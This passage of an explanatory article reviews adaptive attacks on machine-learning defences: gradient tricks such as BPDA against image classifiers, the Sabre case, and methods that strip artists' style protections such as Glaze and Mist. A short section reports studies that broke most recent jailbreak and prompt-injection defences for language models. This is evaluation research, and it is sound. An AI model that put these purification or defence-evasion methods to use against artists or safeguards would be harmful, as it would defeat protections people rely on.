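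The guide also allows a defence to rely on a secret, much like a key, provided that the secret is easy to replace if it leaks and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each picture qualify, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. Under the guide, an attack counts as a break only if it stays within the threat model that the defence's designers stated.

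One reason to borrow from cryptography is that ordinary testing misses rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one directly. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend assuming an "infinitely thorough" adversary, even when nobody is likely to attack the system and the aim is only to learn how badly it can fail.

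Some classifiers come with a proof that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance of each picture in a given set. Such a proof covers only the pictures in that set, but users care about pictures that nobody has tested yet. The proof for the randomised cipher in the previous section, by contrast, covers every message anyone might send.

Machine learning differs most from cryptography in what people mean by "broken". The technical break of AES-128 left every user as safe as before. In contrast, attacks that researchers actually ran cost four of the five classifier defences in the table most or all of their claimed accuracy, and the fifth a third of it. Almost no defence in this field has had a large safety margin, so breaks that only slightly reduce such a margin are rarely an issue.

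Even the defences that survive are weak by the standards of cryptography, where a cipher that revealed three messages in ten would quickly be rejected from a NIST competition. Carlini said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that adversarially trained classifiers usually keep 50% to 70% of their accuracy under the type of attack they trained on. He added that, to an attacker, 70% means "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works". If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

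The field also has nothing like the security levels used in cryptography. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Cryptographers also ignore a tenfold difference when both times are short, but they have schemes that would take astronomically long to break. No known defence for classifiers offers anything comparable. As a result, adaptive attacks have been very good at exposing worthless defences, but researchers have much less experience of judging how far to trust a defence that survives.

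### How to build an adaptive attack

The attacker first reads the paper and the code to find which step of the defence makes existing attacks fail. Complicated defences often depend on one or two parts. Tramèr and colleagues found that one defence contained the operation log(exp(y)). Mathematically this just returns y, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable, and the defence failed once they removed it.

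When the attacker can't simply remove the step, they can approximate it. Take the defence in the table that encodes colours as ones and zeros. With ten levels, it turns the brightness value 0.66 into 1111110000. Changing the pixel very slightly usually flips none of these digits, so the gradient is zero and the standard loop gets no information. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding for computing the classifier's output, but pretended when computing the gradient that each digit rises smoothly. If a defence merely cleans the picture before classifying it, an even cruder trick works. Write g for the cleaning step. Since g(x) is close to x, the attacker can pretend during the gradient calculation that cleaning does nothing:

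∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

The direction is slightly wrong each time, but the errors matter little over many steps. This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a defence includes a random step, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. The designers of the resizing defence in the table had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging the gradient reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

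Next, the attacker needs a loss that covers the whole system. Suppose a classifier gives scores Z₁ to Z_N to its N classes, and a separate detector gives a score D, which is positive when it finds the picture suspicious. Carlini and Wagner combined the two by inventing an extra class with the score

(D(x) + 1) · max Zᵢ(x)

If D is positive, the extra class's score is larger than every ordinary score, so the combined system chooses the extra class. An attacker who makes it choose an ordinary wrong class has fooled both the classifier and the detector. This attack worked every time against one of the ten detectors, and the average size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

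The same attack failed against a detector that relied on randomness, which still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Had the testing stopped there, the defence would have looked fairly good. Carlini and Wagner found that the attack had failed because the detector's score varied too widely for gradient descent to work. They dropped the combined score and instead looked for pictures that fooled many randomised copies of the classifier at once. This succeeded 98% of the time. The detector still had some value, because the changes needed to fool it on handwritten digits were almost large enough for people to notice.

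Another useful loss measures how closely the classifier's internal values for the attacked picture match those for a different picture, regardless of its final answer. Tramèr and colleagues used it against a detector that looked for unusual scores. They changed the attacked picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. After they also adjusted the attack for the detector's random noise, the detection rate fell from a claimed 71% to 0%. Glaze's objective has the same form: it moves the encoder's output for an artwork towards its output for a repainted version.

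Finally, the attacker checks the attack itself, because a failed attack may only mean a mistake in the code. The guide from 2019 lists several tests based on the fact that giving an attacker more power should never make them do worse:

- A loop of many steps should beat a single step, and doubling the number of steps should change little once the attack has settled.
- A larger perturbation budget should bring more success, and an unlimited budget should bring complete success.
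- An attacker who can see the gradients should do at least as well as one who can't.
- Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that the real attack missed.

A violation suggests that something is hiding the gradient or that the attack has a bug.

### One line of code

A 2024 example is Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras that filters a picture before passing it to an ordinary classifier. IEEE S&P, one of the top computer security conferences, accepted their paper, in which they claimed that the best attacks succeeded on only 11% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 29% against the strongest earlier defence.

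Carlini's blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024) explains why the results in a defence paper at that conference could not be right. The paper reported more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change that large can turn any picture into a plain grey square, and with ten digits to choose from, no classifier can get more than about 10% of identical grey squares right. On another dataset, the system was more accurate under attack than without an attack.

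The cause was an error in the test code, which *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) corrected by changing one line. Sabre's filter had a usable gradient, but the test code wrapped the filter in BPDA, which replaced that gradient with a poor one. Without the wrapper, accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 5%, and then to 0% when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of 7. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%. In the interview, Carlini said he needed "an hour or 2".

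The designers replied with three repairs in turn:

1. They added a step that rounded the pixel values, which the published paper had not described. Their substitute for the gradient of this step pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. Carlini put a BPDA wrapper around it, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture, although he had to train that model himself because the designers had not released theirs.
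2. They released a trained model and about 300 lines of changes, including another rounding step, which made the gradient exactly zero. Carlini switched off the rounding while searching for adversarial examples and switched it on again to test them. Accuracy was 0%.
3. They removed all the rounding. The standard attack now raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini put a minus sign in front of the step size to make the attack walk the other way. Accuracy fell to 4%, which is worse than guessing.

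The first repair left some protection on handwritten digits. When the defence rounded every pixel to pure black or white, the attack succeeded only 21% of the time. But an earlier paper had reported a 13% attack success rate against rounding alone, so Sabre seems to have added nothing to it. Carlini never established why the minus sign worked, and the designers did not confirm that result.

In their published reply, they said they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective attack for each picture from a set of existing ones, and that they considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre to be outside the paper's scope. They accepted that the grey-square argument was sound in theory, but said this did not guarantee that any given attack would find such pictures. This reply concedes the main point, because the numbers could be accepted only if the paper claimed no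 more than that certain attacks had failed. A reader of a security paper will take 60% accuracy to mean that no attack can push it lower, and a plain grey square was enough to do so.

### Why a list of known attacks is not enough

Tests against known attacks overstate security partly because researchers tuned those attacks to older defences. A new defence can make an attack's settings unsuitable without making the classifier harder to fool. Designers are also more likely to publish a defence that makes the standard attacks fail, whatever the reason, so those attacks are no longer an independent test.

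Tramèr and colleagues go further and propose an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem", which holds that for any attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. Adding a clever new attack to a list of tests therefore helps only until somebody designs a defence that gets around it, on purpose or by accident. AutoAttack, then the best automated set of attacks, had been run on four of the thirteen defences they tested. It succeeded only partly against two of them, both of which their hand-built attacks broke completely.

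Hand-built attacks are a less even standard than a fixed list of attacks, which gives every defence the same test. Their success depends on the skill and patience of whoever writes them, so scores from different studies are hard to compare. But a successful attack shows that a defence can be broken, however uneven the process was, while a high score on a standard list leaves open whether anyone competent has tried. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one set out to re-test existing ones. They warn against treating even their own checklist as sufficient, since a useless defence could pass every item on it.

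### Language models and the return of weak tests

The progress that the 2020 study recorded did not carry over to language models. Their developers worry about jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce harmful material, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Researchers have proposed many defences against both.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve recent language-model defences. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never worked, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, think language-model defences are tested less well than classifiers were a decade earlier. Many designers reuse a fixed collection of old malicious prompts, or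 run a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defence.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on Google's own model, likewise finds that many academic evaluations use attacks that take no account of the defence. It describes tests of Gemini's defences with adaptive attacks, which were used to avoid what the paper calls security through obscurity. So at least some people who run large systems now apply the stricter test to their own work.

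A good test now also takes more work and computing power. Against image classifiers, a short program that follows the gradient does far better than any person could by hand. Text is harder to search because changing one word can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably, and skilled people still find attacks that automated methods miss. Nasr and colleagues therefore supplemented their automated attacks with an online contest that had more than 500 participants. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors should not count as secure in the way a cipher is.

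## What happened when style-protection tools were attacked this way?

Outsiders began attacking style-protection tools soon after artists could download them. The first attempts were small and proved little. In 2024 Hönig and colleagues ran a much larger test with human raters and got past all three tools they tried. Later researchers have mostly relied on more powerful image models. Few of these attacks depended on knowing how a particular tool works, so they may not count as adaptive attacks.

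### The first attempts

Spawning's *We tested Glaze art cloaking* describes one of the earliest such attacks. Spawning was testing a rival, since it runs a scheme that tells companies training AI models which artists object to their work being used. Its staff protected eight pictures by Salvador Dalí with Glaze's default settings, then applied a "deglazing" process that they explained to Glaze's developers but did not publish. They fine-tuned one model on the protected pictures and another on the deglazed ones. They got past Glaze in less than an hour, and they thought the second model's images clearly looked like Dalí's.

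But the first model's images did too, apart from some leftover texture. Spawning's staff judged the results themselves, and Glaze's makers promise the least protection for famous artists like Dalí. The test is better evidence that Glaze did little to protect Dalí's style even before the cleaning than that the cleaning worked.

IMPRESS, which Bochuan Cao and colleagues published in 2023, was the first purification method designed specifically against style protection. It uses Stable Diffusion's encoder E and decoder D. An ordinary picture that goes through both comes back almost unchanged, but Cao and colleagues noticed that a Glaze-protected picture comes back looking more different. They therefore search for a picture y, close to the protected picture x′, that survives the round trip:

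minimise ‖y − D(E(y))‖² over y, with LPIPS(y, x′) within a budget

This attack exploits the mismatch that Glaze is designed to create between the encoder's output and what the picture shows. However, the search isn't guaranteed to recover the original, because other nearby pictures may survive the round trip just as well.

The Glaze team ran Cao and colleagues' code and reported problems with it in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The IMPRESS paper had focused mainly on artists such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles Stable Diffusion could already imitate. The model might therefore produce a passable Monet even if IMPRESS had failed to remove Glaze's protection. When the team tried two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun, the imitations were full of artefacts. The same happened with Ivan Shishkin and Ivan Aivazovsky, historical painters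 whose work has smooth surfaces. IMPRESS also blurred unprotected pictures.

The Glaze team also objected to the measure of success. It used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to check whether an imitation belonged to the same genre as the originals, so a very bad cubist painting would still count as cubism. The team had used CLIP scores itself until October 2023, when it found that the scores did not reflect the damage that purification does to a picture.

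These are good objections, but the team's own evidence is example pictures from four artists, with no ratings. The pictures show that IMPRESS can fail on such work, but not how often it does.

### Three tools and four attacks

Hönig and colleagues designed their study to avoid both problems. They chose five historical artists and five contemporary ones whose names had little effect on the base model's output, and they relied entirely on human judgement. They protected 18 pictures by each artist with Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth separately. The forger then used a popular public script to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model that all three tools were supposed to protect against.

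Each fine-tuned model produced one image for each of ten prompts, such as "a golden apple" and "a castle in the jungle". Raters saw it beside an image of the same subject from a model fine-tuned on the artist's unprotected work. Five raters per pair said which image had higher quality and which fitted the artist's style better. For one artist, one tool and one method, the result is

success rate = votes for the image from protected pictures / (10 prompts × 5 raters)

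A rate near 0% means protection spoils the imitation almost every time. At 50%, raters can't tell an imitation of protected art from an imitation of unprotected art, though both may be poor.

The researchers compared five methods:

- **Naive mimicry** is the baseline. The forger fine-tunes on the protected pictures as they are.
- **Gaussian noising** adds random noise to each picture. The perturbation is a finely tuned pattern, and noise drowns part of it.
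- **DiffPure** adds noise and then has a diffusion model remove it. The model has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so it tends to restore ordinary detail and not the perturbation. Its inventors proved that this is likely to weaken adversarial perturbations under idealised conditions.
- **Noisy upscaling** adds noise and then uses a model built to enlarge pictures and sharpen their detail. That model has learned to remove noise as it works, and the perturbation disappears along with it.
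- **IMPRESS++** extends IMPRESS with steps that steer the fine-tuned model away from the distorted style and clean up its output. It is the only method of the five that needs the weights of the forger's model.

With ten artists and 15 combinations of tool and method, this came to 1,500 pairs of images. The table gives the average success rates, first for quality and then for style.

| Method | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
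|---|---|---|---|
| Naive mimicry | 22% / 31% | 9% / 19% | 12% / 22% |
| Gaussian noising | 30% / 35% | 21% / 35% | 21% / 31% |
| DiffPure | 32% / 38% | 36% / 37% | 27% / 31% |
| IMPRESS++ | 35% / 28% | 37% / 32% | 32% / 29% |
| Noisy upscaling | 39% / 42% | 43% / 44% | 45% / 44% |

Noisy upscaling was the most effective attack against every tool. Its median rate across artists, averaged over the two questions, was above 40% for every tool. Trying all four attacks and keeping the best image for each prompt worked even better.

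Of the tools tested, Glaze gave the weakest protection against naive mimicry, in which the forger does nothing to get around the tool. Hönig and colleagues put the success rate of this mimicry at 30%, which matches the answers about style; on quality it was 22%. They calculate from the Glaze team's original user study that the rate should have been at most 10%, and they traced the gap to small differences between fine-tuning scripts. The script the Glaze team shared with them used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper names version 2.1, and it made worse imitations of unprotected art than theirs did. Artists can't choose the forger's script, so protection that depends on it is fragile.

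The comparison between tools is not quite even. Glaze ran at its highest setting, but the researchers thought its changes looked no stronger than those of the other tools, and sometimes weaker. Mist and Anti-DreamBooth ran with a perturbation budget of 8/255, about half the budget Liang and Wu give for Mist. Mist might have resisted the attacks better if its changes had been more visible.

Across all three tools, noisy upscaling succeeded 42.2% of the time for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. This answers the Glaze team's main objection to IMPRESS, at least for this attack. For Glaze alone the gap is larger, with success rates averaged across individual artists of 43% for the historical group and 38% for the contemporary one. Under naive mimicry, the averages are 32% and 21%. With five artists in each group, these gaps could easily be chance, but the lower rates for contemporary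 artists are what the Glaze team would expect.

Results also varied widely between artists. Against Glaze, noisy upscaling succeeded 21% of the time for one contemporary artist and 56% for another. The model copied the first artist's style badly even from unprotected work. Hönig and colleagues looked at the pairs of images in which all five raters had preferred the one from unprotected art. In many of them, neither image captured the style, and the one from protected art was clear and showed no trace of the perturbation.

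### How adaptive the attacks were

Hönig and colleagues call their methods simple adaptive attacks, but the term only partly fits. They applied the same methods to all three tools, and the best one can be used without knowing how any tool computes its perturbation. They built the methods mostly from techniques that already existed when the tools came out. IMPRESS++, the most specialised of the four, had no clear advantage over simpler ones. The researchers also could not inspect Glaze's code, which its makers declined to share, so they tested the public Windows program instead.

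Hönig and colleagues adapted the attacks by fixing tests that the toolmakers had already run. Mist's makers had reported that it withstood DiffPure, but they had cleaned the pictures with an outdated, low-resolution model, and a newer one worked much better. Glaze's makers had tried compressing each picture as a JPEG file and then enlarging it. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnified the marks left by compression. Its developers had trained it on pictures with random noise, so the researchers added noise instead of compressing the pictures. With that change, the attack that had failed became the most effective of the four.

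Tramèr and colleagues had taken much the same approach to classifiers in 2020, asking why an attack had failed before accepting that the defence was strong. They usually went on to build an attack around one defence's particular weakness, whereas a general cleaning method was enough against the style-protection tools.

This makes the break more convincing, because the forger needs so little skill. Hönig and colleagues say they were not looking for the best possible method, so their success rates of 39% and 42% against Glaze show roughly what a forger can achieve with standard software. A determined attacker who designed an attack around Glaze might do better.

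### The Glaze team's reply

Hönig and colleagues told the toolmakers about their results before publishing. In a note on its website, the Glaze team thanked them and confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 of the tool and some effect on version 2.0. The team said version 2.1 would come out the same day with what it called "short term tweaks" against the attack, and a stronger update would follow. The two groups disagree about whether a tool is worth releasing if someone may later break it.

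The team's technical objection is that the more of the perturbation noisy upscaling removes, the more of the artist's own detail it destroys, so the forger's model learns a poorer version of the style. The team compares the attack to firing a shotgun at a picture and having a model paint over the holes. It reported the worst damage in faces, textured art and high-contrast work, and said smooth, flat styles were easier to attack.

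The team found the opposite for IMPRESS, which worked worst on smooth surfaces. If both findings are right, a forger can choose whichever of the two attacks works better on a given artist's style.

Hönig and colleagues had directly tested whether noisy upscaling damages pictures. They applied it to unprotected originals by six of the artists, two pictures each, and asked raters to compare the results with the untouched originals. Raters preferred the upscaled version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style. Twelve pictures are not many, and the raters were not artists, who might notice a loss of brushwork that others miss. Even so, the result makes severe damage seem unlikely.

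The Glaze team also based its first examples on its own reconstruction of the attack. After Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the team added an update saying that their version "does produce better quality images". In the update, the team still maintains that the attack's effect varies a lot between styles and is strongest on clear colours and smooth surfaces, especially in styles such as anime that base models have already learned well.

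There is less evidence about newer versions, either for or against them. Glaze 2.0 came out after the user study had ended, so Hönig and colleagues tested it on pictures by a single artist, Stas Voloshin, who draws in a cartoon style and had given permission. The new version changed the pictures more visibly, but noisy upscaling still produced what the researchers considered almost perfect imitations. They got the same result with the second version of Mist. This was an easy case for the attack because the Glaze team considers flat cartoon art the most vulnerable kind, although the team had promised better protection for it in the 2.0 release notes.

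For version 2.1, the Glaze team published a few example pictures and no ratings. *GLEAN* (2024) reports promising results from a network that learned to remove that version's perturbations. Hönig and colleagues add that an update can't help pictures already online with weaker protection, since anyone may have kept a copy.

### Learning a tool's traces

Anyone who can run a protection tool can make as many pairs of clean and protected pictures as they like, much as the attacker in the IND-CPA game can ask for the encryption of any message they choose. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used such pairs to learn what the perturbations look like.

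They trained a network on such pairs to ignore the subject of a picture and output only the perturbation. For a clean picture, the output should be nearly blank. If the output contains enough information, the program flags the picture as protected. It then subtracts its estimate δ̂ from the protected picture x′:

cleaned picture = x′ − δ̂

LightShed flagged 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. The detection program that Glaze's makers tried on their own tool in 2023 did far worse. That earlier result now looks like weak evidence that protected images are hard to detect, though the two results concern different tools and don't contradict each other.

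In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) found that the perturbations of Glaze and Nightshade have a regular structure that follows the main lines and textures of the underlying picture. This helps explain why detection works, because a network has a consistent pattern to learn. Applying one tool on top of the other made the picture easier to detect instead of hiding the first tool's traces.

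Detection alone is useful to a company that scrapes the web, because it can leave out the Nightshade images. It is little use to a forger who has only protected pictures and must remove the perturbation and still produce a good imitation. Foerster and colleagues say that LightShed also removes perturbations, including Glaze's, but their 99.98% figure does not measure style mimicry. The LightShed project page goes further and concludes that neither Glaze nor Nightshade can reliably stop models from training on protected pictures.

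Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists who use Nightshade "are still at risk". The researchers say they want to help build stronger tools, and they share their code only on request and for research.

LightShed is closer to an adaptive attack than noisy upscaling is, because the attacker learns to recognize the traces a specific tool leaves, even without understanding its algorithm. The method is limited because a new version of the tool may leave different traces and require new training data.

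### Cleaning pictures with general-purpose models

By late 2025, attackers barely needed to adjust their methods. *Fragile by Design* (2025) reports that DiffPure, with its default settings, completely defeated recent defences against copying people's faces. Two studies from 2026 carried out attacks with large image models that anyone can download or pay to use.

In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-to-image models with a short instruction to remove the noise. These models work from a compressed version of the picture and rebuild it using what they have learned from enormous numbers of clean images, which tends to remove faint patterns that don't belong in an ordinary picture. The attack takes no account of how the protection works, and larger, newer models generally did better.

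Their paper covers eight case studies, but most concern watermarks, faked portraits or ways to trace who has used a picture. The best evidence on style comes from 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. After the paintings were cleaned with FLUX, an open image model, Van Gogh was among CLIP's top three predictions for 74.6% of the imitations, compared with 1.3% without cleaning. INSIGHT, an earlier attack designed to defeat such protection, reached 48.2%. The Glaze team could raise both of its earlier objections to these figures, because the artist is famous and the imitations were scored with CLIP. Even with FLUX, Van Gogh was CLIP's top prediction for only 4.1% of the imitations.

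Pleimling and colleagues also asked people to judge images, but the questions were about how well the images showed a cat. On every such question, raters preferred the results of cleaning with OpenAI's GPT-4o to those of noisy upscaling or LightShed in at least 87% of pairs. They even preferred the GPT-4o results to images from unprotected photographs.

Raters preferred images from unprotected photographs to LightShed's in more than 85% of pairs, and Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist. The evidence for this is weak, because raters showed no significant preference between images from unprotected photographs and images from Mist-protected ones that nobody had cleaned. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real difference, but it didn't establish that Mist had protected the cat photographs at all. Raters may have disliked LightShed's images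 because LightShed itself damaged the pictures.

The second study, *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about using a model to edit a particular picture, for example by giving a portrait a new background. The researchers ran 2,100 editing tasks on pictures of celebrities, objects and animals. They tested six protection methods, including Mist but not Glaze.

They argue that relying on a surrogate model can be riskier for protective perturbations than for adversarial examples. An adversarial example may just fail to fool a classifier it wasn't designed for. But when an attacker runs protected art through an image model the perturbation wasn't designed for, the model redraws the picture and may erase the perturbation. The attacker can then use the clean copy with any other model, including the one the artist had guarded against.

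To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed the perturbations against Stable Diffusion 1.5 and cleaned the pictures with a model of a newer design. They trained the cleaning model on ordinary pictures with random noise, never on protected ones. When they computed some of the perturbations against a model of the newer design, cleaning with another model of that design still worked. So toolmakers can't solve the problem just by computing perturbations against a newer model.

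The table shows results for Mist from both studies. The first row comes from Pleimling and colleagues and the rest from Zhao and colleagues.

| Task and measure | Protected | Protected, then cleaned | Never protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style mimicry, 19 Van Goghs: CLIP has the artist in its top three | 1.3% | 74.6% | – |
| Style mimicry, three artists: CLIP picks the right style | 0.7% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
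| Copying a subject, 19 categories: images that show the right subject | 34.7% | 61.3% | 59.2% |
| Editing, 2,100 tasks: closeness to the same edit of the clean picture, in decibels | 14.6 | 17.9 | 19.6 after the same cleaning |

The second row covers only three artists and again relies on CLIP scores, so it is less decisive than it looks. In the same test, JPEG compression alone raised the score for Mist from 0.7% to 90.3%, so the protection was weak to begin with. The perturbation budget was also half the one used in the editing tasks. Zhao and colleagues have far more data on editing, but those results are only indirect evidence about style, because editing requires preserving one picture, while mimicry requires a model to learn what many pictures have in common.

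Zhao and colleagues' study also offers some outside evidence on IMPRESS. Edits of protected pictures often came out worse after IMPRESS than with no cleaning, which supports the Glaze team's low opinion of it. But IMPRESS disturbed edits of clean pictures less than the study's own cleaning model did, so the Glaze team's complaint that IMPRESS damages clean images does not seem to apply here.

Neither study set out to find the strongest attack on a particular tool, and Zhao and colleagues say this explicitly about theirs. Pleimling and colleagues did test whether a defender could respond by running their cleaning step inside the loop that computes the perturbation. With a tool against faked portraits, the attack still worked on 83% of 17 test pictures. With SIREN, which marks pictures so that their owner can tell whether a model has trained on them, cleaning still reduced the share of detectable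 marks from 99% to zero. In both cases the search for a better perturbation stalled. These were brief attempts by people whose main interest was the attack, and they did not cover style protection, so they are only weak evidence that such a defence is impossible.

### How newer defences test themselves

Some recent papers still contain little about forgers who try to remove the protection. Kang and colleagues, whose program PATINA chooses a protection method for each artwork, ran their main experiments without purification. They added it in separate runs on 100 of the artworks with three of the protection methods. One of the purification methods was JPEG compression, which they describe as a conventional test. The minimum level of protection that PATINA aims for in the main experiments is therefore a minimum against a forger who doesn't purify the images.

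The threat model in *VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is much harder to defend against because it includes an attacker who knows the algorithm and the surrogate model, and who may design a special attack or change how the forger's model works. They examined 24 earlier defences and found that the encoder's output for a protected picture stays much closer to its output for the original than to the tool's decoy target, so a model can still recover the picture's real content.

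Stable Diffusion's encoder produces an average value for each number in the latent representation and a measure of uncertainty around it. Most tools try to shift the averages, but the uncertainty is about eight times as sensitive to small changes in the picture. VOID increases the uncertainty and also weakens the influence of the prompt, so that the forger's model should produce meaningless noise instead of a recognisable image in the wrong style.

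Qiu and colleagues tested VOID against ten ways of copying or editing images. They measured the damage with FID, a distance between two collections of images. The average FID was 365 with VOID and 113 with the best earlier defence. They report that VOID also withstood purification and adaptive attacks, which took its mechanism into account. Adaptive attacks are the right kind of test, but VOID's own designers ran these, and most of the classifier defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their designers' adaptive tests. FID is also one of the automatic measures that Shan and colleagues warned against in their reply to IMPRESS.

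Protection can also be built into the model. In the workshop paper *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (October 2026), Kang, Park and Ahn imagine a company that releases a model trained to produce a high-contrast pattern in response to protected pictures. A user can try to remove this behaviour by training the model further. One pass through the attacker's data removed it when the company had used ordinary training. When the company had prepared the model by simulating long attacks, most of the protection survived 20 passes, but the model became worse at reproducing unprotected pictures.

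The researchers acknowledge that this proves little. They ran one removal attack at one setting and didn't look for a better one, an approach they call "fixed rather than searched". The attack changed only the encoder, although the defence also alters part of the decoder, and they didn't tune it against the defence. They measured editing, not style mimicry, and a second run of the same training kept noticeably less protection. They describe the result as a delay for an attacker with one consumer graphics card, "not security".

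The scheme also assumes that the attacker can't get an unmodified copy of the parts the company changed. The experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a stand-in, and its original weights have been public for years. A forger who wants to use that model can load those weights and skip the attack.

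## How can a test tell whether mimicry succeeded?

In a cryptographic security game, the challenger checks whether the attacker has won by comparing the guessed bit with the real one, which requires no judgment. Style mimicry has no correct answer to compare against, so every success rate in the previous section came from people's opinions of pictures or from a computer score meant to stand in for those opinions.

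One good imitation proves little about whether a protection works, because a fine-tuned model sometimes fails to imitate unprotected art and sometimes imitates protected art well by chance. This differs from cryptography, where recovering a single key is enough to break a cipher. A test of mimicry can only measure how often imitation succeeds, and that rate depends on who judges the images, what they compare them with and where they set the pass mark.

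### Artists as judges

Shan and colleagues argue that only professional artists can reliably judge whether an imitation captures someone's style. Artists also have the most to lose from mimicry. Of the people in the Glaze survey who called themselves artists, 62% had five years' experience or less, so "professional" includes many people early in their careers.

The participants had a stake in the outcome, since 97% expected AI mimicry to reduce some artists' job security. If they had rated every AI imitation a failure, every protection tool would have looked effective. But when they saw imitations of 23 artists made from unprotected work, 77% called them successful or very successful, and fewer than 5% called them unsuccessful. This is a useful check, but the main question asked how well Glaze had protected the artist, and participants who wanted the tool to work could still have rated it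 generously in doubtful cases.

A more serious weakness is that participants compared the imitations only with the artist's originals. Hönig and colleagues point out that models often fail to copy a style even from unprotected pictures, so the tool gets credit for those failures in a survey like this. The effect was small with Stable Diffusion, but with DALL·E-mega, a weaker image model, artists rated the protection of living artists' work as successful 32% of the time when the work had no protection.

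Hönig and colleagues would also have preferred artists as judges, but most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the limits of protection tools. A few agreed that the attacks had copied their styles, but that was not enough for meaningful statistics. So the large survey of artists on Glaze is the one its makers ran, and the strongest evidence against the tool comes from judges other than artists.

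### Paid raters

Those judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each task covered one artist and 176 pairs of images, and paid $24 for an estimated 90 minutes. Paying five workers for each of ten artists comes to about $1,200, which almost any research group can afford.

In their reply to IMPRESS, Shan and colleagues object that lay raters often lack the expertise to judge mimicry and that their ratings vary a lot. Hönig and colleagues answer that ordinary viewers are potential customers, so an imitation that satisfies them can cost the artist work. Some artists in the Glaze survey similarly said they could spot the differences on close inspection but doubted that the public would. This is a good argument for using lay raters when the artist sells to the public, but not when the clients are art directors.

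The researchers also had to make sure the workers paid attention, because in a pilot their answers were barely better than chance. They added a training session, warm-up questions about noise and artefacts, and 20 control pairs with an obvious answer, and they rejected anyone who got fewer than 80% of the controls right. Someone guessing at random would pass about 0.6% of the time. But in the style controls, workers only had to tell an imitation from a version of it that looked like a photograph. This screens out people who aren't looking, but not people who would miss a loss of brushwork.

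Inattention matters a great deal in this design because random answers pull every rate towards 50%, which is also the score of a perfect attack. The published results limit how much damage it could have done. Suppose a share f of the answers were random, and attentive raters chose the image made from protected art with probability p. Then

observed rate = (1 − f) · p + f/2

When the forger did nothing to get around Mist, raters chose the protected-art image for quality 9% of the time. Even if attentive raters never chose it, the share of raters who guessed, f, could not have exceeded 18%. Correcting for that much guessing lowers the quality result for noisy upscaling against Glaze only from 39% to 37%. The limit on guessing is higher for the style question, where the correction lowers the result from 42% to 36%. Raters may have guessed more often when a pair was close, but carelessness is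 unlikely to explain the main finding.

### Automated scores

A computer score takes almost no effort to produce and is calculated the same way for every tool. Shan and colleagues could apply theirs to 199 artists, compared with 13 in the survey. They used CLIP to sort each imitation into one of 40 genres, and counted the protection as successful if the artist's real genre was not among the top three results. CLIP is good at this task, with the right genre in its top three for 96% of paintings from an online art collection and 94% of digital works.

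A score based on whether CLIP recognizes the right genre overlooks poor image quality, as the Glaze team objected in its reply to IMPRESS. Artists rated DALL·E-mega imitations made from unprotected art as failures 32% of the time, while CLIP found the wrong genre in only 6% of them.

Newer scores measure style more directly. Kang and colleagues, who built the PATINA program, mainly use CSD, a network trained on images that carry style labels. They measure how similar generated images are to the original artwork in three cases: when the forger fine-tunes on the original (S₀), when the forger fine-tunes on the protected version (Sₚ), and when the base model has had no fine-tuning (S_b). The protection score is

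s = (S₀ − Sₚ) / (S₀ − S_b), limited to the range 0 to 1

A score of 0 means that protection made no difference, and 1 means that training the model did not help the forger. The formula includes the comparison with unprotected art that the Glaze survey lacked.

The pass mark still depends on human opinion. Five raters used sample images to choose the score for the minimum level of protection, which the paper calls the 50% threshold because about half of the forger's images fail at that level. Their choices for CSD ranged from 0.35 to 0.60, and Kang and colleagues used the median, 0.40. An artist who agreed with the strictest rater would call many "protected" artworks unprotected.

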